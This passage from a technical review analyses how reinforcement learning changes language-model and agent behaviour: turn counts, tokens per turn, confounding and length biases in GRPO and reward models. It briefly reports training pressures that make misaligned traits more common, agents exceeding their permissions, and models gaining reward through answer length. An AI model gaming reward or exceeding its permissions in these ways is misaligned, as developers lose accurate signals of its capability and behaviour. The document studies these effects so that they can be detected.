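The last experiment tracked quantities inside the model, where the transmission term can matter. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base for 20 updates on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, again rewarding only correct answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, to break down the model's internal activity into 32,768 features, and followed 15 of them. Before training, five had the most positive correlations with reward (about 0.26), five had the most negative (about −0.37 to −0.40), and five had almost no correlation.

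The experimenters first trained only the layers above the one where they measured the features, so the feature scores of any given text stayed fixed. Positively correlated features generally rose, and negatively correlated ones generally fell. The controls shifted temporarily at times but stayed close to their starting levels overall. Over three runs, the covariance predicted the change at each update with a correlation of 0.98 and a slope of 1.02.

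Most of the change in behaviour was over after three to five updates, although accuracy on the training batches kept improving, from 16% to 63% over the run. Behaviour would level off like this if its association with reward had faded, as the one between length and success did in the checking example, but the experiment did not establish the cause.

Training all the layers reintroduced the transmission term. For the positively correlated features, its average size was 55.2% of the average change, compared with 2.1% for the negatively correlated ones. One feature moved in the opposite direction from its selection term. Over the first three updates of one run, selection raised it by about 0.10, but the model's internal response to the same text fell by about 0.15, so the measured level went down. The sampling behind these estimates was poor, but fresh samples that didn't rely on reweighting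 gave the same signs in all three runs. A developer who uses a changing model to judge tool calls could be misled in the same way, because the score could fall while the calls improve.

All of this evidence comes from small models and short runs. The two language models have half a billion and two billion parameters, and every rollout was a single short message without tools. The algebra carries over to turn counts, but how strongly behaviour changes along with the reward in long runs with tool-using agents has not yet been measured. Estimating $\omega$ would also be harder there, because it is a product over every token the model wrote. Even with answers of at most 256 tokens, 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 equally weighted ones in a comparison of checkpoints three updates apart at the start of training. For rollouts of many thousands of tokens, measuring the trait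 before and after is likely to work better.

### Predicting which way a measure will go

Soubki and colleagues present the equation as a way of accounting for changes that have already happened. It can't forecast them by itself, because computing $\omega$ requires the model that the update produces. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gets a forecast by adding assumptions. Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that show a behaviour, and $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log-odds. Let $g$ be the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how far its average reward lies above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of attempts. Then

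$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2k\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where $k$ is a constant of the training recipe. In the worked example, $g$ starts at about $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes rare behaviours slow to spread. At 50% prevalence it is 0.25 and at 1% it is about 0.01, so with the same advantage the rare behaviour gains log-odds some 25 times more slowly.

The Beam developers fitted the constant on one run and used it to predict gains on different components of the reward, starting from the model before reinforcement learning. They report that initial prevalence is informative, but that adding selective advantage makes the forecast more accurate. That fits *PRIOR*, where starting with more tool calls didn't reliably make tool use last. A forecast that keeps $g$ at its starting value can still be badly wrong. For length in the checking example, it would predict the long share rising towards 100%,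 but $g$ falls to zero and the share stops at 57%.

When a behaviour is very rare, chance largely determines whether training reinforces it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied whether agents learn to switch to a new action after their own failures. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts containing a success with the new action. Below a threshold the agents kept their old habit, above it they learned the new action and applied it widely, and near it the result was largely luck. If a behaviour appears in one rollout in 10,000 and succeeds half the time, 100 updates with 32 groups of eight, as in the mathematics experiment, would produce an average of about 1.3 groups containing such a success. More than a quarter of runs would produce none. Two seeds of one configuration could therefore develop different habits, and neither would be good evidence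 about the configuration. The study covers one kind of conflict and one family of algorithms, and its fitted model failed to predict results at lower learning rates or other model sizes, so each set-up needs its own estimate of the threshold.

The same problem can keep a behaviour from coming back. The run that stopped using Python made no tool calls in most of its steps, so the rewards in those steps contained no comparison between using Python and not using it.

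These forecasts treat each behaviour as if it rose or fell on its own merits. A neural network doesn't store a separate probability for every rollout, so making one more probable also changes others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) includes this effect in its equation for the growth of rollout $i$. In simplified notation,

$$f_i \propto \sum_{x'} \sum_j \Pr(j \mid x')\, K_{ij}\, a_j$$

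where the sums run over all training problems $x'$ and the rollouts $j$ on them, $a_j$ is an adjusted version of rollout $j$'s advantage, and $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly an update on $j$ also affects $i$. A strategy, which is a group of similar rollouts, grows at the average rate of its members. Its growth on one problem therefore depends on what succeeds on all the others.

A model might train on both web search and arithmetic tasks. If a second query often finds the answer on the search tasks, the model learns to make one. It may then start making second queries on the arithmetic tasks too, where they are useless. Turn count would rise on arithmetic even though it isn't associated with reward there. The Price equation still holds, because $\omega$ reflects the whole update, but a developer who looked only at arithmetic rewards would find no reason for the rise. The loss function can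 also change a measure, since some ways of averaging over tokens make answers longer regardless of reward.

Covariance with $\omega$ adds all these influences together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at three other organisations, studies which training pressures make a trait more common. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying those pressures, and reports empirical tests across reinforcement learning pipelines. The motivation is safety, since developers who know which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common can change that part of training rather than suppress the trait afterwards. If turn count has doubled, the corresponding question would be how much of the increase came from reward on the same tasks, how much from spillover from other tasks and how much from the loss function.

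OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking flags for misaligned behaviour across the steps of reinforcement learning and using them to help decide whether to continue or modify training. An agent that increasingly exceeds its permissions is a problem whether that behaviour causes reward or merely accompanies it. The distinction matters more for turn count, because extra turns are good only if they help the agent complete the task.

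A developer can check whether the association still holds by comparing the success rates of long and short rollouts on the same tasks at several checkpoints. In the checking example, the gap is 20 percentage points at the start, 13 after one update, 5 after two, and eventually zero. Even if the gap persists, something else that long rollouts have in common could be causing it, and only an experiment that changes length directly could rule that out.

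## Turn count

Turn count records how long a model worked, but not what it did. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) describes two coding agents that took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line bug fix in Django, a web framework. The first agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and solved the task. The second, running GPT-4 in the same software scaffold, found the right file but edited it repeatedly. It produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

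A high turn count can mean that the model is exploring, checking its work, repairing a mistake or looping, or that the task is hard. Even a long rollout that succeeds may not be worth encouraging. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites the AgentLens study, which found that many passing rollouts succeeded through brittle trial and error.

A low turn count can come from a model that knows what to do, but also from one that guesses or gives up. In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) tested agents on deliberately vague requests, including one from a user who had heard that a big game was coming up and wanted to know when. GPT-4o-mini guessed basketball without asking which sport the user meant, found a playoff game in a news snippet and gave that date.

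Bundling several tool calls into one message also lowers the turn count. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, reports that one model averaged 31.3 tool calls in 20.0 messages per rollout. Sending three calls per message would cut that to about ten messages.

### Hard tasks take more turns

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones, and a developer sorts the rollouts into short and long.

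| Tasks (invented) | Short rollouts | Of these, successful | Long rollouts | Of these, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 17 (85%) |
| Hard | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All | 100 | 62 (62%) | 100 | 37 (37%) |

Long rollouts succeed more often than short ones on both easy and hard tasks, yet their pooled success rate is 25 points lower. This is because 80 of the 100 long rollouts are attempts at hard tasks, and those attempts usually fail whatever their length. Difficulty is a confounder, a third factor that affects both length and success and so distorts the association between them. Giving easy and hard tasks equal weight removes the distortion, and short rollouts then succeed 42.5% of the time and long ones 55%.

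A change in the mix of tasks can also distort a training curve. If the software stops drawing tasks that the model already solves, the mix gets harder as training goes on. With 20% easy tasks and 80% hard ones, the share of long rollouts in this example rises from 50% to 68%, and the success rate falls from 49.5% to 33%. The model would seem to be getting slower and worse, although it hadn't changed. Turn counts from two runs, or from two points in one run, are therefore comparable only on the same tasks.

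### Comparisons within the same task

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed rollouts from three coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source Python projects. For every agent, failed rollouts were longer on average, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The study counts a thought, an action and its result as three steps, while *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) counts all three as one iteration, so their absolute lengths are not comparable. The counting method has less effect on percentage differences within one study.

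The comparison pools tasks of every difficulty. Failed rollouts were longer than successful ones within each agent, but that pattern is little help in judging which agent is better. On the Verified version of the benchmark, SWE-agent solved 333 tasks and OpenHands 265, even though SWE-agent's successful rollouts averaged 152 steps and OpenHands's averaged 54. The two agents used different language models, which may explain both differences.

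Mehtiyev and Assunção repeated the analysis on 9,374 rollouts from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 Verified tasks. They first looked at each agent separately and again found that failed rollouts were longer, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, as one would expect if task difficulty caused the pattern.

They then compared agents within each of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. The pattern reversed, with successful rollouts averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successful rollouts were longer on 263 of the 416 (63%).

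This comparison holds the task fixed but not the agent, because each agent attempted each task only once. Agents with stronger models may usually take more steps and also solve more tasks, without the extra steps helping. That would matter less to someone choosing a run, who mainly wants to know whether models with longer rollouts tend to be better. But these agents used 14 language models and solved from 15.1% to 79.2% of the tasks. Runs that start from one model differ far less, so a pattern found across models as different as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 may not hold between two runs that differ only in learning rate.

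Reinforcement learning logs allow a comparison that fixes both the task and the model, since GRPO already makes several attempts at each task with nearly the same weights. Let $M$ be the groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. The average difference in length is

$$D = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{g \in M}\left(\bar{S}_g^{\,\text{success}} - \bar{S}_g^{\,\text{failure}}\right)$$

where $\bar{S}_g^{\,\text{success}}$ is the mean number of turns in the successful rollouts of group $g$, and likewise for the failures. A positive $D$ means that, on the same task, successful attempts tend to be longer.

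Even $D$ can mislead, because models often take extra turns when something goes wrong. Suppose a model attempts one task eight times. In five attempts, its first fix works and the rollout ends after 8 turns. In the other three, the first fix fails and the model continues to turn 20, succeeding in one of them. The successes average 10 turns and the failures 20, so $D$ is −10. Yet the extra turns raised the number of successes from five to six. A developer who concluded that short rollouts are better, and kept the run with the fewest turns, could end up with a model that gives up after its first failed fix.

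### Rollouts that hit a limit

Most training software stops a rollout after a fixed number of turns or a fixed time. If rollout $i$ would take $S_i$ turns without a limit and the cap is $C$ turns, the log records $\min(S_i, C)$. When a rollout reaches the cap, the log shows only that it needed at least $C$ turns, which statisticians call censoring.

Suppose that in run A, 90% of rollouts finish in 10 turns and the other 10% get stuck in a loop that would last 100 turns. In run B, every rollout takes 14 turns.

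| Mean turns (invented) | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 30 turns | 12 | 14 |
| Cap of 100 turns | 19 | 14 |
| Leaving out the looping rollouts | 10 | 14 |

Run A looks shorter under the lower cap and longer under the higher one. Leaving out the rollouts that hit the cap is worse, because it hides the loops completely. The median is more stable. It is 10 for run A under either cap, and it stays correct as long as fewer than half of the rollouts reach the cap. The median would also miss the loops, so the share of rollouts that hit the cap belongs next to it.

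Turn limits also affect the correlation between length and success. Under a 30-turn limit, a rollout that would have succeeded on turn 35 is recorded as a 30-turn failure, so the limit contributes to the link between long rollouts and failure. The agent that navigated code repositories generally did better with a higher turn limit, which suggests that such cases occur. In Majgaonkar and colleagues' data, the longest successful and failed OpenHands rollouts all have 295 to 297 steps on both versions of the benchmark, which is consistent with a cap of about 100 turns, counted as three steps each.

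Time limits are harder to correct for. Raoof and colleagues set no turn cap for their reinforcement learning runs, but stopped the agent after 1,800 seconds and gave timed-out rollouts a reward of zero. Late in one run, about 80% of the rollouts timed out. At that point, the mean and median turn counts mostly reflect how many turns fit into half an hour. A slow server or longer messages would lower the count by making each turn take more time, and a developer could mistake a model that was running out of time for one that had become more efficient.

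Some software forces an agent to answer when it reaches the limit. In the *ToolTurns* tests, an agent that had used up its 15-message search budget got one more call, with a prompt to answer from the results so far. A rollout like this can succeed, so its reward and final message don't show that it was cut short, and the developer has to log why each rollout ended.

The capped mean is still a valid measure of resource use. If the product will use the same cap on similar tasks, run A will average 12 turns per task. But that figure shouldn't be treated as the number of turns the model needs.

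### Few tool calls and unfinished requests

Gholami and colleagues tested nine models on the same 2,620 problems. Each problem is a dialogue in which a simulated user makes a vague request and then two follow-up requests, and the agent can ask questions or call web services. A language model judged whether the agent had resolved each request, and its judgments agreed substantially with those of human judges (Cohen's κ of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). The same model also rated each dialogue for efficiency, meaning how sparingly the agent used tool calls and turns. The study reports the number of calls to web services, which is a rough substitute for turn count in the sense used here.

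| Agent | Calls per dialogue | Efficiency (0 to 1) | Final answers that give up | Requests resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.6 | 0.696 | 6.9% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.604 | 0.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 0.573 | 1.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.3 | 0.520 | 6.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 4-31B | 10.6 | 0.529 | 1.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.7 | 0.494 | 12.4% | 55.2% |
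| Qwen3.5-397B | 14.0 | 0.444 | 7.9% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6 | 0.433 | 7.1% | 57.0% |
| GLM-5.2-744B | 17.4 | 0.439 | 0.6% | 67.9% |

GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest calls and led on efficiency, but only GPT-OSS-120B resolved fewer requests. The two best agents were Claude Opus 4.8, with the second-fewest calls, and GLM-5.2, with the most. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Calculated from these figures, it is −0.03 between calls and requests resolved, so the number of calls is almost no help in telling which agent is better. Between calls and efficiency it is −0.97, so ranking the agents by efficiency gives almost the same order as ranking them from fewest calls to most.

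The give-up rate was far more informative. It ranked the agents in nearly the reverse order of their success, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93. Some of this correlation is built in, because an agent that gives up on a request will usually fail it. If the agents would otherwise have resolved every request they gave up on, giving up would explain about half of the 13-point gap between GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.8.

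GPT-5.4-mini also handled 28.3% of the opening requests without calling any service, and resolved only 44.3% of those. It resolved 57.6% of all opening requests, which implies a success rate of about 63% when it did call a service.

An agent can give up and still earn a high rating. In one problem, the user wanted details of a Samsung phone, but the service's list of brands was cut off at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini fetched the list again and gave up, then did much the same on both follow-ups. It resolved none of the three requests but scored 0.925 for overall dialogue quality. Claude Opus 4.8 tried identifiers that weren't in the list, told the user that the database was unreliable and answered from memory. It scored 0.60, although the judge counted all three requests as resolved. Gholami and colleagues do not say which agent behaved correctly. A developer who wants every answer to come from a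 tool might prefer the agent that gave up, in which case even a lower give-up rate would not clearly be better.

These comparisons cover nine finished models of very different sizes from several developers. They show that a low turn count can go with good or bad performance, but they don't estimate how turn count correlates with performance among runs that share a starting model.

### Training on longer examples

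Raoof and colleagues found a benefit from favouring longer rollouts when training a model before any reinforcement learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's rollouts, and tested three ways of filtering the 10,000 examples. Keeping only rollouts with at least five turns gave an average score of 19.9% on three benchmarks of coding and terminal use. Removing rollouts that had timed out gave 18.4%, and removing those that involved subagents gave 17.1%. The comparison has no unfiltered baseline.

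Longer rollouts also contain more text, so the five-turn filter might have helped only by giving the model more to learn from. To test this, the researchers built two training sets of about 145 million tokens each. One had 9,859 rollouts of at least five turns, and the other had 14,470 rollouts drawn at random. The model trained on the longer rollouts averaged 18.0%, against 14.5% for the other. It scored 5.4 points higher on bug fixing and 3.8 points higher on one set of terminal tasks, but its 1.3-point lead on the remaining set was within the noise.

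This is reasonable evidence that the extra text does not explain the whole benefit, though only one model was trained per condition. The five-turn filter scored 19.9% in the first comparison and 18.0% in the second, with almost the same number of examples, so a two-point difference could easily be noise.

Matching the number of tokens does not control for task difficulty. Very short rollouts probably come mostly from easy tasks, so the filter may have helped by removing those tasks. An earlier experiment in the project offers some support for this, since the average rose from 14.1% with random tasks to 17.4% with the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote its longest responses. But choosing the tasks with the shortest responses also raised the average, to 16.0%, so difficulty can't be the full explanation either.

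The filter selects examples for a model to imitate, and it sets only a minimum number of turns. It removes rollouts that end almost immediately, but it doesn't show whether 50 turns are better than 20, or that a run is better when its own rollouts are longer.

### Uses that the evidence supports

Developers can use turn count to detect faults if they track it on a fixed set of tasks. The share of rollouts that hit a limit and the share that end without a tool call are better signs of a fault than the mean, because a run in which some rollouts loop and others stop too early can have the same mean as a run without these faults.

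Turn count is also a fair basis for choosing between runs that perform equally well, if each turn costs money or makes a user wait. It then measures an expense or delay that the developer wants to reduce, so it doesn't need to predict quality. But equal performance is hard to confirm, because even a test on 500 held-out tasks can miss a gap of several percentage points.

The evidence does not support ranking runs by turn count to find the most capable model. Measures of what the model does with its turns look more promising. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, across the 19 agents they studied, those that made their first edit later solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). The share of steps spent on validation, such as running tests, correlated less strongly with success (0.50). The second-best agent solved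 78.5% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on validation, so a rule that rejected runs with little validation would have rejected it.

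## Tokens per turn

How much a model writes in a rollout depends on how many turns it takes and how much it writes in each one. With the pooled average, the two multiply exactly:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i S_i \;\times\; \frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i S_i}$$

The left side is mean tokens per rollout, and the right side is mean turns times tokens per turn. The identity fails if the developer calculates tokens per turn by averaging each rollout's own ratio. For run A in the opening example, that average is 400. Multiplying it by the run's mean of 4 turns gives 1,600 tokens per rollout, but the true mean is 1,200.

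Turn count and tokens per turn can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model takes 10 turns of 200 tokens early in training and 4 turns of 600 tokens later. Turns have fallen by 60% and tokens per turn have tripled, so the total has risen by 20%, from 2,000 tokens to 2,400. The model may have learned to plan several steps at once, bundle its tool calls, or write one script that replaces five commands. It may also have stopped looking at results between steps. Both measures can also fall together. The tool-calling agent that halved its turns also cut its total text by a factor of 3.5, so its text per turn fell by about 43%.

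### Reasoning, visible text and tool arguments

One message can contain reasoning that the user never sees, text addressed to the user, and the arguments of a tool call, such as a search query, a program or the contents of a new file. The total number of tokens can stay the same while the lengths of these parts change a lot.

| Tokens per turn (invented) | Reasoning | Visible text | Tool arguments | Total |
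|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 150 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
| Late checkpoint | 40 | 20 | 240 | 300 |

The later model does most of its work in code, but a log of total tokens per turn would not show this change. Developers who train their own model have the full text, so they can count the tokens in each part separately if the software marks where each part begins and ends.

Almost all research on length concerns models that answer in a single message without tools. In that setting, tokens per turn equals tokens per rollout, and most of the tokens are reasoning. The results apply less well to tool arguments, whose length depends heavily on the task.

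### Growing length as a sign of reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, January 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained using GRPO with rewards only for correct answers and correct formatting. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its average response grew steadily longer. The paper presents this growth as the model learning to use more thinking time. It also reports that the model reflected and checked its work more, and that its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

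At least part of the growth in thinking length came from a higher limit on response length. The developers raised the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 at step 8,200 of 10,400, and both length and performance jumped. The paper nonetheless attributes the longer thinking to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications".

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found that it also used reflective phrases already, such as "Aha" and "wait". R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

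Reward can also rise without longer responses. In *Rank-R1* (2025), which trained models to reorder search results, reward increased throughout training but responses did not get noticeably longer. The paper suggests this was because the task needed less reasoning than mathematics and the models had already learned to follow instructions. When *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded length directly, responses became much longer, but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

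### Length bias in the GRPO loss

Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth to the loss function. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so each token of response $i$ has a weight proportional to $A_i / L_i$. In the earlier group with two correct responses out of eight, this gives:

| Response | Advantage | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
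|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token in a 100-token wrong answer. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers more strongly than long ones. Among correct answers, it reinforces the short ones more.

Average length can stay the same overall while wrong responses get longer and correct ones get shorter. Suppose half of the responses have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, and a quarter of each group is correct. In an idealised update that changes each response's probability in proportion to its weight per token, short correct responses gain exactly as much probability as short wrong ones lose, and the same is true of long responses, so the overall average stays at 550 tokens. But if the update makes short correct responses 17% more probable,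 the average wrong response grows from 550 to 562 tokens and the average correct one shrinks to 518.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that positive and negative samples roughly balance in a GRPO step, which keeps the bias small, and that the bias matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm that leaves many more tokens out of each update. The paper also expects low accuracy to lengthen responses. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) makes the same argument about hard training sets, where more of the rollouts are wrong. The formula alone doesn't imply that low accuracy lengthens responses, because GRPO's advantages sum to zero in every group. For example, six wrong answers at −0.58 balance two correct ones at +1.73 in total. Any further effect of low accuracy on length must have another cause, such as how a neural network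 generalises from one response to another.

Experiments suggest that training on incorrect responses contributes to the growth in output length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method led to longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead of the response's length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which had given extra weight to questions that were very easy or very hard. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each version, and length rose along with reward in both runs. Under standard GRPO, length kept rising after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO curbed this later increase. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers,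 with no loss of reasoning performance.

Responses still became longer as reward rose under the corrected loss, so the original loss explains only part of the growth. The correction changes two terms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Liu and colleagues found the same division in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm, including those in TRL and verl, although it is not part of PPO's formula. Results from projects that reproduced R1-Zero's growth using PPO therefore do not rule out the artefact. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, gives every token in a group equal weight. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes the remedies in both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial and heuristic.

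For an agent, the bias can raise either turns or tokens per turn. If the software divides by the total number of tokens the model wrote in a rollout, a long failed rollout gets the same discount whether it consists of many short messages or a few long ones.

Like turn limits, token limits can cause valid long rollouts to count as failures, as *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) points out. The zero reward then teaches the model to write less. The survey describes one project with a limit of about 24,000 tokens, where responses settled near 9,000, and another with a limit of 16,000, where they settled near 5,000. The two projects differ in other ways, but tokens per turn is hard to compare between runs with different limits.

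### Length bias in reward models

When no program can check the answer, developers often train a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If people chose the longer answer slightly more often, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They then measured how much of the gain remained when they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The win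 rates in the table are against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by simulated human annotators.

| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain left at similar length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

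The 2.0% for WebGPT is based on few comparable answers, because answer lengths before and after training hardly overlapped. The share was 15.1% in a variant that kept the model closer to its starting point. Still, most of the reward gain on WebGPT and RLCD came from longer answers.

A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can explain at most part of this result. The longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those from the model trained with the length-only reward. Training for length seems to have improved something besides length.

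Singhal and colleagues found no remedy that worked in every setting. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter and beat those from standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.

Developers have since tried to remove the bias and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether five reward models scored correct answers to school mathematics problems above wrong ones. The correct answers came in concise versions averaging 171 words and verbose versions averaging 477. An older model favoured the verbose versions. Several newer ones penalised them so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time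 Intervention* (2026) still lists a preference for long responses among the biases to correct.

Tokens per turn can therefore rise or fall because the grader scores longer or shorter answers higher. Singhal and colleagues' comparison is a practical way to check for this. If reward has risen but answers of the same length score no better than before, the model has mostly learned to change the length of its answers.

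### Length and correctness on the same question

Difficulty confounds length in tokens just as it does turn count, so several studies from 2026 compare many responses to the same question.

*Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer responses were less accurate even among responses to the same problem. Reading them suggested that many of the long ones were long because the model had made a serious mistake early on and never recovered. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the pattern depended on how often the model solved the question. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of its correct answers, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. Length made little difference on questions it nearly always solved or nearly always failed.

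Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, removed the effect of early mistakes by comparing pairs of responses that followed the same plan. They sampled 25 models repeatedly and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long, using a language model to confirm that the plans matched. For Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it shrank to about zero once the plan was fixed. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a mathematics benchmark. A family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from the longer response, and some models without reasoning training gained more on easier problems.

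Wang and Reid also had a language model label the extra text without telling it which response was correct. Checking, unlike restating or elaborating, distinguished longer responses that did better than their shorter partners from those that did worse, most clearly in the distilled models. Because this comparison holds the plan constant, it leaves out any benefit that extra reasoning might have in helping a model find a better plan.

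Instructing models to write more or less tests the effect of length more directly. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) gave models the same questions with prompts ranging from encouragement to skip steps to requests to show every step, and error was lowest at an intermediate length. The best length can differ between benchmarks. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, one 32-billion-parameter model did best with a cap of 2,000 tokens on one benchmark and 1,000 on another.

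*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the deep-thinking ratio as a better measure of effort than length. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and a provisional prediction can be read after each layer. The ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, its correlation with accuracy averaged 0.69, compared with −0.59 for token count.

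These correlations are less impressive than they look because each was calculated by sorting responses into five bins and correlating the bin averages, which removes most of the variation between single responses. Unless the responses were sorted separately for each question, differences in question difficulty could also explain part of the result. Self-certainty, a simpler measure of how concentrated the model's predictions are, had a correlation of 0.61.

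The token-count figures are more useful to a developer. For GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning setting, response length correlated positively with accuracy on three of the four benchmarks (0.50 to 0.87). At the highest setting, the correlation was negative on all four (−0.76 to −0.97). This is consistent with responses being too short at the lowest setting and too long at the highest, though the smaller GPT-OSS-20B showed negative correlations at every setting.

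### Overthinking in coding agents

An agent can also spend tokens imagining what a tool would return instead of calling it. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 19 models fixing bugs on SWE-bench Verified. The paper gives the number of rollouts as 4,018 in the abstract and 3,908 in the results section.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each rollout from 0 to 10 without being told whether the fix had worked. It gave high scores to rollouts in which the agent planned at length without acting, issued several dependent actions without waiting for results, or stopped without checking its solution. Four experts scored 20 rollouts by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with the model's.

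Across models, each additional point on the scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower for reasoning models and 16 points lower for the others. Differences in general ability could explain part of this, since smaller models also had higher scores. The score also partly measures poor work directly, since an agent that stops without testing its fix will often fail.

Cuadron and colleagues then used the score to choose between attempts. OpenAI's o1 solved 21.0% of the tasks at low reasoning effort, for $400, and 29.1% at high effort, for $1,400. Making two low-effort attempts at each task and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3%, for $800, and making three solved 30.3%. The score therefore helped to pick the better attempt at a task, which is a rollout-level result. The costs appear to leave out the judge, since $800 is exactly twice the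 $400 for one attempt at each task.

A high overthinking score doesn't necessarily mean that a model writes a lot. The average score for o1 was about 14% higher at low effort, where it uses fewer reasoning tokens, than at high effort (2.77 against 2.43), although the paper's text gives the difference as 35%. The score also misses repetition, because the judge is told to give the best possible score to an agent that keeps applying the same failed fix, as long as it waits for each result.

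### What a change in tokens per turn can mean

Longer messages most plausibly reflect better reasoning when the model solves more held-out tasks, its correct answers have become longer along with its wrong ones, and the added text contains checks that sometimes change the answer. Asking the trained model to reason more briefly on the same tasks is a useful test. If it does just as well, it did not need the extra tokens. Cutting it off is a weaker test, because a model stopped in the middle of a calculation may fail even if a shorter calculation would have been enough.

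The loss is a more likely cause if wrong answers account for most of the growth and the growth continues after reward levels off. Long wrong answers alone don't prove this, because a model also tends to write more after an early mistake. The developer can check how the code averages the loss over tokens, and can do a short second run that divides by a constant instead to see how much of the growth disappears. If the jump is sudden and comes right after a change to a length limit, that change is enough to explain it.

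Repetition is easier to detect. Counting word sequences that recur within a message finds verbatim loops, and the share of messages that hit the token limit usually rises with them. These counts miss paraphrased repetition, so someone has to read a sample of messages. For agents, it is also necessary to count repeated tool calls, because an agent that resends the same command with a short comment each time uses few tokens per turn.

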